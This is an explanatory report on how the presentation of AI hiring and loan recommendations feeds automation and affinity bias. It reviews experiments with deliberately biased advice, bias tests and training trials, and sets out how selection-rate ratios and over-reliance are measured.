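# Presenting AI recommendations to reduce bias in hiring and other screening decisions

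## How AI shortlists can bias the people who choose from them

Employers, banks and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen more people or cases than their staff have time to review. In hiring, such a system typically reads the applications, estimates how well each fits the job and recommends some of them to a recruiter. The recommended set is the shortlist, and the recruiter, loan officer or call screener who picks from it is the decision-maker. *Check the box!* (2023), an experimental study of recruitment software, describes the hope that the software will draw attention to good applicants whom a hurried recruiter would pass over, and that the recruiter will catch the software's mistakes.

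People tend to follow automated advice even when it is bad, which is called automation bias. They also tend to favour applicants who resemble themselves, which is called affinity bias. The way a shortlist is displayed can strengthen either bias.

### One vacancy, 200 applications

The volume of applications explains much of the software's appeal. Recruiters process about 291 applications for every hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to a recruiting firm's figures in Axios (2026). If a hypothetical vacancy for a payroll administrator drew 200 applications, 100 from men and 100 from women, one person would need ten hours to read them all at three minutes each.

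The hiring manager writes down the requirements, and a colleague enters them in the software's settings, making a payroll certificate compulsory and two years' experience desirable. People make these decisions before anyone has looked at an applicant. The system then extracts jobs, dates and qualifications from each résumé and drops 40 applications in which it finds no certificate. It gives each of the remaining 160 a matching score from 0 to 100 for how well the applicant fits the job, and ranks them by score. The recruiter's dashboard shows her the top 50, ten to a page, each with a name, a score and a two-line summary. The other 110 are under a tab marked "other applicants", and the 40 that the system dropped do not appear anywhere. She opens some résumés, skips others and invites ten people to interview.

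So in practice she chooses among only 50 people. If the system missed an applicant's certificate because the applicant used its old name, she can't correct that by reviewing the shortlist more carefully. She can still find the applicant in 51st place, but only if she looks beyond the shortlist. For the applicant in fourth place, all the information is on the screen or a click away, and the remaining question is how she interprets it.

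Real employers automate much the same steps. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, found that employers tend to use these tools early, before an applicant deals with any person, and mainly for graduate roles and jobs that attract many applicants. Its evidence came from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the lawyer Carter (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the ICO also found that employers often rely on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, though the sample is too small to estimate what percentage do.

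### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Much of the research concerns pilots and doctors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no flag. An employer makes an error of commission by inviting an unqualified applicant from the top of the payroll list, and an error of omission by never looking at a strong applicant among the 110. The error of omission is much harder to notice because the employer never meets the applicant.

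A recruiter can make either error whether or not she has looked at the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) defines weak automation bias as following the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias as knowing of that evidence and following the system anyway. An interface that requires the recruiter to open each résumé helps if she would otherwise not look, but it does little if she reads that an applicant has never run a payroll and still invites him because his score is 91.

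Part of the explanation is that checking takes effort, which people try to limit. *Check the box!* draws on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory from 1986 in which people process information either quickly, by relying on surface cues, or more slowly, by weighing the content. They are more likely to rely on surface cues when they are short of time or the information is thin or ambiguous, and a matching score is a very convenient cue. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted annotation task. People were less likely to correct the system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Annotation differs from hiring, but clicking through to a résumé also takes extra effort. Earlier reviews summarised by Romeo and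 Conti report that greater accuracy can make the problem worse, because users stop checking a system that is nearly always right and so miss its errors.

The score may also act as an anchor, a first figure that people start from and adjust away from too little. A recruiter may dismiss a gap in employment as a detail after seeing a score of 91, but treat the same gap as a warning after seeing a 58. Bengio and colleagues briefly mention anchoring on a first suggestion as one of the shortcuts that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract, but not in connection with hiring.

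The order of a shortlist affects which candidates get attention. A tired reader who gets to row 5 may never get to row 45. *Check the box!* cites a review of clinical software in which the prominent placement of a recommendation on the screen influenced automation bias. There is little evidence on this for recruitment, though the trade outlet HRTech Edge reports that recruiters with overwhelming queues often looked only at the first wave of applications. That habit favours people who applied early, but when a list is sorted by score, it means the ranking largely determines the decision.

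People also feel less responsible for a decision the more others are involved in it, an effect called diffusion of responsibility, and they can easily shift blame to software from an outside vendor. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility, or approve it because they lack the time, context or skill to do anything else. Adding a colleague may not help, since crews in one of the flight-simulator studies that *Check the box!* summarises were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. In another, making participants responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

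Researchers disagree about how much training can reduce automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a widely used review, concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But in process-control experiments, participants who experienced the system's failures during training relied on it less afterwards. These findings can both be true if training reduces errors without coming close to eliminating them. Experiencing a failure also probably teaches people more than reading about one.

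### Affinity bias

Affinity bias is favouring people who resemble oneself in background, interests or identity. It rests on the similarity-attraction effect, an older finding in social psychology that people tend to like those who are like them. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) gives the most detailed account of this bias in hiring. Between 2006 and 2008, Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite investment banks, law firms and consultancies, 40 from each industry, and spent nine months in one firm's recruiting department. She also asked those who screened résumés to talk through some invented ones.

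These evaluators' judgments of "fit" depended a good deal on applicants' leisure activities. One invented applicant, Blake, listed lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a "scrappy" law firm rejected him because of those sports, even though his grades met the firm's minimum and he had relevant work experience. A personnel manager at a more upper-class investment bank picked him because of the lacrosse. A consultant who had been a college athlete ranked the two athletes in the pile first and second, and declined to interview applicants from more prestigious universities who had higher grades and relevant experience.

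Rivera traces the preference for similar applicants to three sources. First, firms had made cultural fit an official criterion, and 117 of the 120 interviewees used similarity to judge it. Second, evaluators understood people like themselves better. For example, a banker who had studied at Yale rated an applicant highly because he knew that the applicant's soft-sounding degree there was among the most competitive. Third, shared interests made evaluators excited about an applicant, who needed someone to argue for them when the committee met. Similarity sometimes carries real information, as it did for the Yale applicant, so it is hard to argue a recruiter out of relying on it. The preference was also largely conscious, and many evaluators deliberately used themselves as the model of a good hire because they had done well in the job.

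Evaluators gave fit less weight where they had other evidence about applicants. When asked to rank their interview criteria, 30 of 40 law-firm evaluators and 26 of 40 bankers put fit first, compared with only 16 of 40 consultants, whose firms gave applicants a business problem to solve. The three industries differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. The invented résumés also varied in several traits at once, and Rivera presents them as prompts for discussion, not as an experiment.

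Her setting was unusual because every applicant had already cleared a high bar. She points out that cultural similarity matters more once large differences in quality are gone, for instance when employers cut a long list to a short one. An AI shortlist puts a recruiter in roughly the same position. If the top 50 payroll applicants all have the certificate and score between 78 and 91, the lacrosse distinguishes them.

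This kind of affinity doesn't always follow sex or race. The firm Rivera observed hired women and ethnic minorities at higher rates than men and white applicants, and shared culture still mattered when the evaluator and applicant had the same sex and race. An audit that compares only demographic groups could miss this affinity entirely.

### When the two biases meet

Suppose the payroll recruiter used to play competitive hockey. So did applicant A, a middling candidate. Applicant B shares no hobbies with the recruiter but is better at payroll.

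If the system wrongly ranks A first, automation bias and affinity bias both push the recruiter towards A, and she has no inclination of her own to resist the mistake. This can realistically happen when the system has learned from past decisions by recruiters much like her. If the system rightly ranks B first, automation bias pushes her towards B and affinity bias pushes her towards A. If automation bias is stronger, she makes the right choice without exercising any judgement.

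A warning that the system makes mistakes may get her to open B's résumé in the first situation, but in the second it gives her a respectable reason to drop B in favour of the hockey player. Hiding hobbies, schools and names gives her less to feel an affinity with, but also less information for catching a wrong score, so she probably relies on the score more.

Romeo and Conti cite research suggesting that opposing biases in a recruiter and an AI system may not cancel out, because people can over-rely on models that reinforce their own biases and under-rely on models that would correct them. Under this pattern, called selective adherence, a recruiter who favours A would follow the system when it favours A and overrule it when it favours B.

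### What a designer can change

The vendor that builds the software and the employer that configures it control at least eight things. The last column gives reasons to expect an effect, but not evidence of one.

| Design choice | In the payroll vacancy | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Which applicants appear | 50 on the main list, 110 behind a tab, 40 nowhere | The recruiter cannot choose someone she never sees |
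| Order | By score, by date or at random | Early rows get more attention |
| Score | "91", "strong match" or no rating | A number can anchor her, and 91 looks better than 89 even if the gap is noise |
| Wording | "Recommended" or "meets 4 of 5 requirements" | A verdict invites agreement; a description leaves her something to judge |
| Explanation | Highlighted words, or a rating for each requirement | It can speed up checking or take its place |
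| Timing | Score before or after she rates the résumé herself | An opinion of her own gives her something to compare with the advice |
| What the screen leaves out | Names, photographs, schools, hobbies | Less material for affinity, and less for verification |
| What users learn | A briefing, a notice, or practice on known errors | She may learn when to doubt the system |

Romeo and Conti are cautious about explanations as a remedy, because very technical ones, and even very simple ones, may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. They put more faith in designs that get users to verify things for themselves. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* likewise argues for "friction", features that interrupt easy agreement. But friction takes time, and the software was bought in large part to save time. Even the shortlist of 50 takes two and a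 half hours to read at three minutes a résumé.

Hiding a detail from recruiters also doesn't remove it from the system. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, some of the recruitment tools that the British regulator audited in 2023 and 2024 inferred gender and ethnicity from applicants' names, and some let recruiters filter out applicants with protected characteristics.

### Counting the effects

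A common way to compare groups is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.80 is often treated as a warning sign. Say the payroll shortlist contains 30 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. A ratio that low should be explained, but it does not prove discrimination, because more of the men might hold the certificate.

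The ratio depends on where in the process it is measured. If the recruiter then invites six men and four women to interview, she has taken 20% of each group on her list, a ratio of 1.00, and her own step looks even. Measured against all 200 applicants, the interview rates are 6% and 4%, and the ratio is again 0.67, because she has preserved the gap in the system's shortlist. The ratio is also unstable with numbers this small, since inviting one more woman and one fewer man would bring the overall ratio to 1.00.

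Reliance is measured differently, by counting how often people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance). Parasuraman and Riley, in an influential paper on automation, called over-reliance "misuse". For example, three recruiters might each make ten yes-or-no decisions with the same advice, of which seven pieces are right and three are wrong.

| Recruiter | Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | Agreement with the system | Correct decisions |
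|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Second | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Third | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

All three agree with the system 80% of the time, but the first makes considerably better decisions than the system, the second does exactly as well, and the third does worse. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a recruiter's judgement is good. A high rate could mean that the recruiter never looks, that she looks and the system is usually right, or that she would have picked the same people without it. Telling these apart requires knowing which advice was wrong, whether she opened the résumés, and what similar recruiters choose without advice. An auditor checking whether a legally required human review is genuine faces the same difficulty.

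In an experiment, the researchers know which advice is wrong, usually because they planted it. An employer sees how the people it hires turn out but seldom learns how the people it didn't hire would have done, so it mostly cannot measure its rate of over-reliance. It can still calculate its agreement rate from the software's logs and its selection-rate ratio from its own records.

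## A résumé-screening experiment with racially biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) built racial bias into simulated AI recommendations to measure how much of it carried over into people's choices. They asked 528 online participants in the United States to pick applicants for interview. Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White men about equally often. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, usually to about the same degree.

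Employers count on people to catch this kind of mistake. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

### What participants saw

Each participant worked through four hiring scenarios, each with a short job description and the names and résumés of five men. The participant had to choose three of the men to interview. The résumés disappeared after four minutes, and the participant then had to submit a choice. This allowed about a minute for each qualified applicant, which the researchers considered realistic for résumé screening.

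Four of the five men were qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth man, whose work history was in a different occupation, served as an attention check. He was of yet another race, which also helped to hide the purpose of the study. Participants who avoided him had to pick three of the four qualified men, so every valid choice included either one or two White men. The main outcome was the probability of a majority-White choice.

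The system marked each applicant with a green check if it recommended an interview and a red cross if it did not. It gave no matching score or ranking and did not hide any applicants. According to the instructions, reasons for a prediction might also appear, but the experiment did not vary explanations.

Everyone did the first scenario without advice. The other three came in random order:

- Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White applicant.
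- Moderately biased advice favoured one race at a rate taken from real AI models.
- Severely biased advice recommended both qualified applicants of one race and neither of the other.

To set the moderate rate, the researchers had three language models rank thousands of versions of the résumés against the job descriptions, and counted whose names appeared in the top 10%. For high-status jobs, an average of about 74% of those names were White. The moderate condition is therefore the realistic one, at least for those three models. The researchers had no access to commercial recruitment software, which may be more or less biased. They reversed the moderate rate to create equally strong advice in favour of non-White men.

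Eight of the 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, had average salaries of roughly $110,000 to $135,000. The other eight, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000. Each participant saw only the higher-paid, high-status jobs or only the lower-paid, low-status ones. Many Americans associate being White with high status, so this split let the researchers check whether advice is more persuasive when it fits a stereotype.

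The résumés had to be equally good so that a preference for one man would not reflect his experience. The researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each occupation, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. They then added names and club memberships that signalled race, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union. The matching worked well for most occupations, but the four histories for home health aides differed quite a lot.

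The researchers recruited 575 people, who completed 2,300 scenarios. They dropped 345 scenarios (15%) in which the participant picked the unqualified man. They also found that some early participants had seen neutral and moderate advice in the wrong proportions, and dropped those scenarios too. That left 1,526 scenarios from 528 people.

### How closely choices followed the advice

The table compares the share of advice that favoured White applicants with the estimated probability of a majority-White choice.

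| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: choices | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.493 | – | 0.414 |
| Neutral | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.500 | 0.537 |
| Moderate, favouring White men | 0.737 | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.704 |
| Moderate, favouring non-White men | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.227 |
| Severe, favouring White men | 1.000 | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.848 |
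| Severe, favouring non-White men | 0.000 | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.138 |

For high-status jobs, the probability that participants chose a majority of White candidates was 0.49 without advice, 0.75 when the advice moderately favoured White men and 0.90 when it severely favoured them. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the advice in either direction. When it was severe, they resisted the advice measurably, but only slightly.

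One way to express this is to divide the distance that participants moved by the distance that would have brought them fully into line with the system. Wilson and colleagues do not calculate this themselves, but it follows from their figures for high-status jobs:

- Moderate bias towards White men: (0.750 − 0.493) / (0.737 − 0.493) ≈ 1.05
- Severe bias towards White men: (0.904 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) ≈ 0.81

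So participants moved essentially the whole way towards moderately biased advice (the extra 0.05 is well within the noise) and about four-fifths of the way towards severely biased advice. The same calculation gives 1.06 and 0.81 when the advice favoured non-White men. The values for low-status jobs range from 0.67 to 1.04, but they are less reliable because the two conditions without biased advice gave rather different starting points (0.414 and 0.537), although that difference was not statistically significant.

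For high-status jobs, recommendations biased in either direction moved participants about equally on average. Selective adherence should have produced a difference, because participants would have followed the advice that matched their own prejudices and resisted the rest. The response to the advice also did not differ significantly according to whether the non-White men were Black, Asian or Hispanic. This pattern looks much more like automation bias, although an average could conceal individuals who leaned in opposite directions. The experiment provides little evidence about affinity bias, because the researchers' statistical models did not include the participant's own race.

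*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that people followed even moderately biased AI up to 90% of the time, but the 0.90 figure is for severe bias, and the figure for moderate bias is 0.75. The 0.90 figure also isn't the share of recommendations that participants accepted. Under severe bias, two men had green checks and the participant had three places to fill, so anyone who accepted both recommendations made a majority choice for the favoured race, and the third place still went to a qualified man of the other race.

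If 75% of choices contain two White men and one non-White man, and the rest contain the reverse, a qualified White man has an 87.5% chance of an interview and a qualified non-White man has a 62.5% chance. The selection-rate ratio is then 0.71, already below the usual warning line of 0.80. Under severe bias towards White men, it falls to about 0.58, compared with 0.99 without advice. These ratios are also derived from the published probabilities, and they depend on the generous number of interviews. With only two places, a participant who accepted both green checks under severe bias would have interviewed nobody of the other race.

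Tiredness or practice can't explain most of the change between the scenario without advice and the later ones. They might explain some of it, since the scenario without advice always came first. But the neutral scenario came at a random point among the last three, and in high-status jobs it produced almost the same result as no advice.

### Participants who thought little of the advice

After the screening, only 8% of participants rated the recommendations as poor, even though almost everyone had seen at least one biased set. Participants who rated them as poor were still influenced by them. For high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to prefer White men when the recommendations severely favored non-White men than when they had no advice.

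Another 15% said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. When severe bias matched the usual stereotype, with White men recommended for high-status jobs and non-White men for low-status ones, this group's choices changed by only 4% on average. When the bias was reversed, they changed by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to spot a bias they expect. If so, teaching recruiters about familiar kinds of discrimination could still leave them vulnerable to kinds they don't expect.

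That idea needs a proper test, because the analysis was exploratory and 8% of 528 is only about 42 people. Roughly a quarter of them would have both screened for high-status jobs and seen advice that favoured non-White men, so the 44.6% figure may be based on about ten participants. People also gave one rating for all the advice they had seen, including the neutral set, and may have misjudged what influenced them.

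### Why equal applicants matter

No single recommendation was clearly wrong, so following the advice was not strictly over-reliance. All four qualified men were suitable, and a participant who couldn't separate them could use the green checks as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse applicant. The experiment shows that biased advice can influence how people choose between similar applicants, but not that they would pass over a visibly better applicant because he had a red cross. The effect would probably be smaller if following the advice meant doing that.

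Close calls are common in hiring, though, especially on a shortlist. Each choice can then be defensible even when the choices together are discriminatory. Nobody in the experiment could see that pattern, because each person got only three sets of recommendations, each with a different level of bias. A recruiter who uses one system for years has a better chance of noticing, but she might still need to fill many vacancies before she could detect a moderate bias.

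The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. About 63% reported some experience of hiring or managing employees, but that could include supervisors who had never read a résumé. Experience did not help predict their choices, which is weak evidence that professionals would respond similarly. The participants also faced none of the usual consequences of a bad hire, which may have made them less careful.

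The researchers included only male applicants because an earlier audit of AI résumé screening had found larger gaps by race than by gender. The results therefore don't show how people respond to advice biased against women, or against women of a particular race.

### Taking a bias test first

The experiment also included a possible remedy, the implicit association test. This computer task, introduced in 1998, uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links two ideas. In this version, a participant might press one key for White faces and words such as "capable", and another for Black faces and words such as "incapable". Later the pairings switch. Someone who sorts faster under the first pairing gets a score indicating a stronger link between White people and high status. The task takes about five minutes, and some employers already use it in training on unconscious bias.

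The researchers randomly assigned participants to take the test either before or after they screened résumés. Those who screened first tended to prefer White men more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, this gap shrank or reversed. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black applicants was 13.0 percentage points higher and the preference for Hispanic applicants was 12.7 points higher.

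The paper's abstract presents this as a 13% increase in choices that go against racial stereotypes, and the University of Washington's announcement states that bias dropped 13%. The evidence is weaker than these statements suggest. The interaction between job status and task order was statistically significant (p = 0.006), meaning that the order seemed to change how status and race were connected. But none of the pairwise differences between conditions was significant. The 13-point figures are best read as a trend that another experiment should check.

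The trend for Asian applicants came from the low-status jobs, where participants who took the test first were 12.6 points less likely to prefer Asian men. This counts as going against a stereotype that links non-White people with low-status work, but it is not an improvement for the applicants, because an Asian man applying to be an usher has a smaller chance of an interview.

There is also no good evidence that the test helped people resist the AI system. If it had, its effect should have been larger when the advice was biased than when there was none, but the interaction between advice, job status and task order was far from significant (p = 0.62). The test may instead have slightly changed participants' own leanings across all the scenarios.

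The difference matters because the main problem was the AI's advice, not participants' own leanings. Without that advice, participants on average showed almost no racial preference for high-status jobs. A recruiter can't find out what the software has learned by testing her own associations, but a warning about system errors at least directs her attention to the software.

### Whether bias training changes behaviour

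Studies of bias training that didn't involve AI help readers judge how seriously to take the 13-point trend. They mostly suggest that people's answers to tests and surveys are easier to change than their behavior.

The score is an unreliable basis for training. Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020), a critic's blog post, collects studies in which people took such tests twice. The correlation between the two results was about 0.4 when the tests were a few hours apart and 0.22 to 0.30 when they were a few days apart. A recruiter who scores as strongly biased may well not do so a few days later. In the résumé experiment, participants' scores did not help predict their choices either. Wilson and colleagues infer that any benefit might come from being reminded of stereotypes, in which case another reminder could work just as well.

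Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, examined whether behaviour changes when these associations do. They combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures ranged from practising new associations to setting people a goal of being unbiased. Many of them changed the test results, usually only a little, and their effects on behaviour were generally trivial. Changes in test results did not explain the changes in behaviour that did occur.

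This is fairly strong evidence against the theory that weakening someone's automatic associations will make them act more fairly. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because more than 80% of the samples consisted entirely of students, fewer than 7% were followed up after a delay, and only about a sixth included any measure of behaviour. Forscher and colleagues also caution that imprecise measurement could have hidden a real link.

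Evidence from an actual workplace supports the same conclusion. *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 3,016 employees of a global company who volunteered for an hour of online training. The researchers randomly assigned them to a course on bias or a similar-looking course on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up. The bias course explained stereotyping, gave participants feedback on their own implicit association test and had them practise ways to overcome bias.

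At the end of the course, those who had studied bias expressed more support for women and were more willing to admit their own biases. The researchers then tracked how employees responded when the company contacted them about programmes that seemed unrelated. Three weeks after recruitment for the training closed, employees could nominate colleagues for informal mentoring. At six weeks they could nominate someone for an award, and at 14 weeks they could offer to speak to a new hire. Across all employees, the course had no significant effect on how they treated women in any of the three programmes.

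The course had some effects in smaller groups. Women in the United States nominated more women for mentoring, about one extra for every five women who took the course. American employees also recognised more colleagues from racial minorities, but this increase came from employees who were themselves from minorities. These are real benefits, but the groups that employers most want to influence barely changed. The trial didn't measure hiring decisions, and its null results are for behaviour weeks after the lesson.

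More recent studies suggest that timing may matter. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024) studied teachers in Italy, who gave immigrant pupils lower grades than native pupils of similar ability. The gap was smaller among teachers who learned their own test result before grading. In a second experiment, general advice on avoiding bias worked about as well on average, but teachers with stronger negative stereotypes changed only when they learned their own result. This is the best evidence in favour of the test, but it concerns feedback on a personal score, and Wilson and colleagues describe a sorting task without such feedback.

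In the study closest to recruitment, *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring*, Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at a large telecommunications and engineering firm. Some hiring managers received a link to a seven-minute video, with no test, just before they decided whom to interview. In the video, two senior executives told managers to judge applicants on skills, to think about what their team lacked, and to try to hire someone with an under-represented background or perspective. The trial covered 10,433 vacancies and 3,385 managers, and the analysis included managers who never watched the video.

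Women became 3.0 percentage points more likely to be shortlisted, a relative increase of 12%, and applicants from abroad became 2.7 points more likely, a relative increase of 13%. The firm also became 2.1 points more likely to hire applicants from abroad. The researchers had not planned the analyses of nationality in advance. The effect on hiring women was not statistically significant. A second version of the video, which made a similar case in terms of team effectiveness and never mentioned diversity, had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes compared with no video.

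Arslan and colleagues can't say which part of the video worked, because it combined good timing, specific advice, senior speakers and an explicit commitment to diversity. They acknowledge that managers may simply have changed their criteria or complied with a request from senior leaders. Such a request can change who gets an interview without making anyone less biased or better at spotting bias in a recommendation.

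## Recruiters and bank staff advised by fair and discriminatory systems

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, with 1,411 human-resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose between pairs of real people and were paid more if they picked better applicants. Some received no advice, while others received advice from an AI system that used applicants' gender and nationality, or from one that did not.

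The recruiters and bank staff rarely changed their choice because of either system's advice, and they followed the discriminatory system about as often as the fair one. Even so, the discriminatory system's advice shifted their preference from women to men.

### How the researchers built the systems

Gaudeul and colleagues began by recruiting 528 adults in the two countries as applicants and measuring their performance, because nobody can check which invented applicants would have done a job better. For the job, applicants added sets of four numbers for five minutes and managed 61 sums on average. For the loan, they decided how much to give back if a banker lent them 100 points that then grew to 300. They could keep everything, but on average they returned 108.

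Each HR professional later earned four points for every sum solved by the person they hired, minus a wage of 100 points. Each banker earned whatever the borrower returned. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

The researchers then trained four models, one fair and one discriminatory for each task, to predict whether an applicant would rank in the top 30%. All four used age, education, income and an "interview score", which came from a short questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality. Both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, their 2024 conference paper on the same study.

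To build the fair models, the researchers first tried reweighting the training data to even out the treatment of different groups. They could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so they deleted both. This is a fairly crude way to make a model fair, because income can partly stand in for gender. It also reduced accuracy from about 91% to 85%, on a task where always answering "no" would be right 70% of the time.

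### What the professionals saw

Before making any choices, each professional rated the importance of the six characteristics and named the type of applicant they preferred on each, such as German or Italian. The researchers showed them a table of their answers. Those who would receive advice then saw the system's preferences in the same format.

The researchers also told one group that their system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that their system minimised the influence of both and that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate on those grounds. Everyone was free to disregard the grades.

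Each professional then chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs. The screen showed the applicants side by side, with a grade from "++" to "− −" next to each characteristic and an overall grade at the bottom. The grades for the characteristics served as an explanation and came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. In one example from the conference paper, a German man has an overall "+" and an Italian woman an overall "−". The word "Female" has a "− −" next to it, the worst grade on the screen.

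So the discrimination was visible. Most pairs differed in gender or nationality but not both, and the overall grades were never more than two levels apart. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 got no advice, 474 got advice from the fair system and 477 got advice from the discriminatory one.

### How often they followed the advice

When one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

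Dividing the distance people moved by the distance to full agreement, as was done earlier for the résumé-screening experiment, gives (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.10. The values for high-status jobs in that experiment were between 0.81 and 1.06. The 0.10 figure is rough because it assumes that professionals without advice would have agreed with the system half the time, but the difference between the experiments is far too large for that assumption to explain.

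Professionals followed the fair system no more than the discriminatory one, contrary to Gaudeul and colleagues' prediction. They also didn't rate it as fairer or more accurate, even though the researchers had told them exactly how the two systems differed. Labeling a system as discriminatory evidently does not guarantee that users will trust it less.

Following the advice would have paid better, as the table shows.

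| | HR: sums by the person hired | Banking: points returned |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without advice | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with the discriminatory system | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| The discriminatory system's recommendation | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Chosen with the fair system | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| The fair system's recommendation | 61.2 | 114.9 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than if they had chosen at random, and advice did not improve their results. Judged by earnings, they under-relied on the advice, but at the experiment's exchange rate, ignoring it cost an HR professional only about 84 cents with the discriminatory system and 22 cents with the fair one. The applicants picked by the fair hiring system solved an average of 61.2 sums, about the same as the average for all applicants, so there was little reason to follow its advice. The systems' advantage may also be overstated, because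 they were trained on the results of the same 528 people they assessed.

### How the advice changed who was chosen

To measure discrimination, the researchers estimated how each difference between two applicants affected the choice. In simplified form, the equation is:

probability of choosing the first applicant = a + b × G + c × N + the effects of age, education, income and interview score

G is 1 if the first applicant is a woman and the second a man, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if they have the same gender. N is defined the same way, with Italian in place of woman and German in place of man. If b were 0.05, a woman would have a 55% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man. The researchers estimated the equation separately for each of the three groups to compare b under no advice, fair advice and discriminatory advice.

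Professionals favoured women when they had no advice, showed no preference with the fair system, and favoured men with the discriminatory system. So when Gaudeul and colleagues write that fair AI reduced gender bias, they mean that women lost an advantage. An employer that wanted to hire more women might not welcome this, although equal treatment requires it.

The discriminatory system's advice could reverse the direction of a bias despite having so little influence, because it favoured men every time. The professionals' other reasons for choosing varied from pair to pair and partly cancelled out. An employer that checked only how often its recruiters agreed with the software would find a rate close to chance and might wrongly conclude that the software was harmless.

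The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. Professionals without advice favoured Germans overall, and those with the discriminatory system discriminated against Italians. There was also some affinity bias. When asked for their preferences, Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians, and people also leaned towards their own gender and age group. Of these shared traits, only nationality had a significant effect on the choices people made without advice. The effect remained significant after the researchers accounted for stated preferences, which they take as a sign that the bias was partly unconscious.

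The experiment can't show which part of the fair system caused its effect. The system gave different recommendations, showed no grade for gender, and came with a statement about avoiding discrimination. That statement alone might have reminded some people to ignore gender.

### Whether this was selective adherence

*Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2023) is the main source for selective adherence, the habit of following only the advice that suits one's beliefs. In it, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

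The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened about equally with algorithmic and human advice, which suggests that people can use advice from either source to justify acting on a stereotype. A third experiment, with civil servants instead of members of the general public, did not find this selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits had made officials more alert.

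Gaudeul and colleagues describe their own results in similar terms. They conclude that professionals overrode the fair system to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the discriminatory one more often when it shared their preferences. Both statements can be true without any selective adherence. Consider two imaginary recruiters whose system recommends a man over a woman:

| | Chance of choosing the man without advice | With advice, if both respond equally | With advice, if adherence is selective |
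|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter who prefers men | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Recruiter who prefers women | 40% | 45% | 40% |

The recruiter who prefers men agrees with the system more often in the last two columns, but she is more receptive to it only in the last one. In the middle column, she would mostly have chosen the man anyway.

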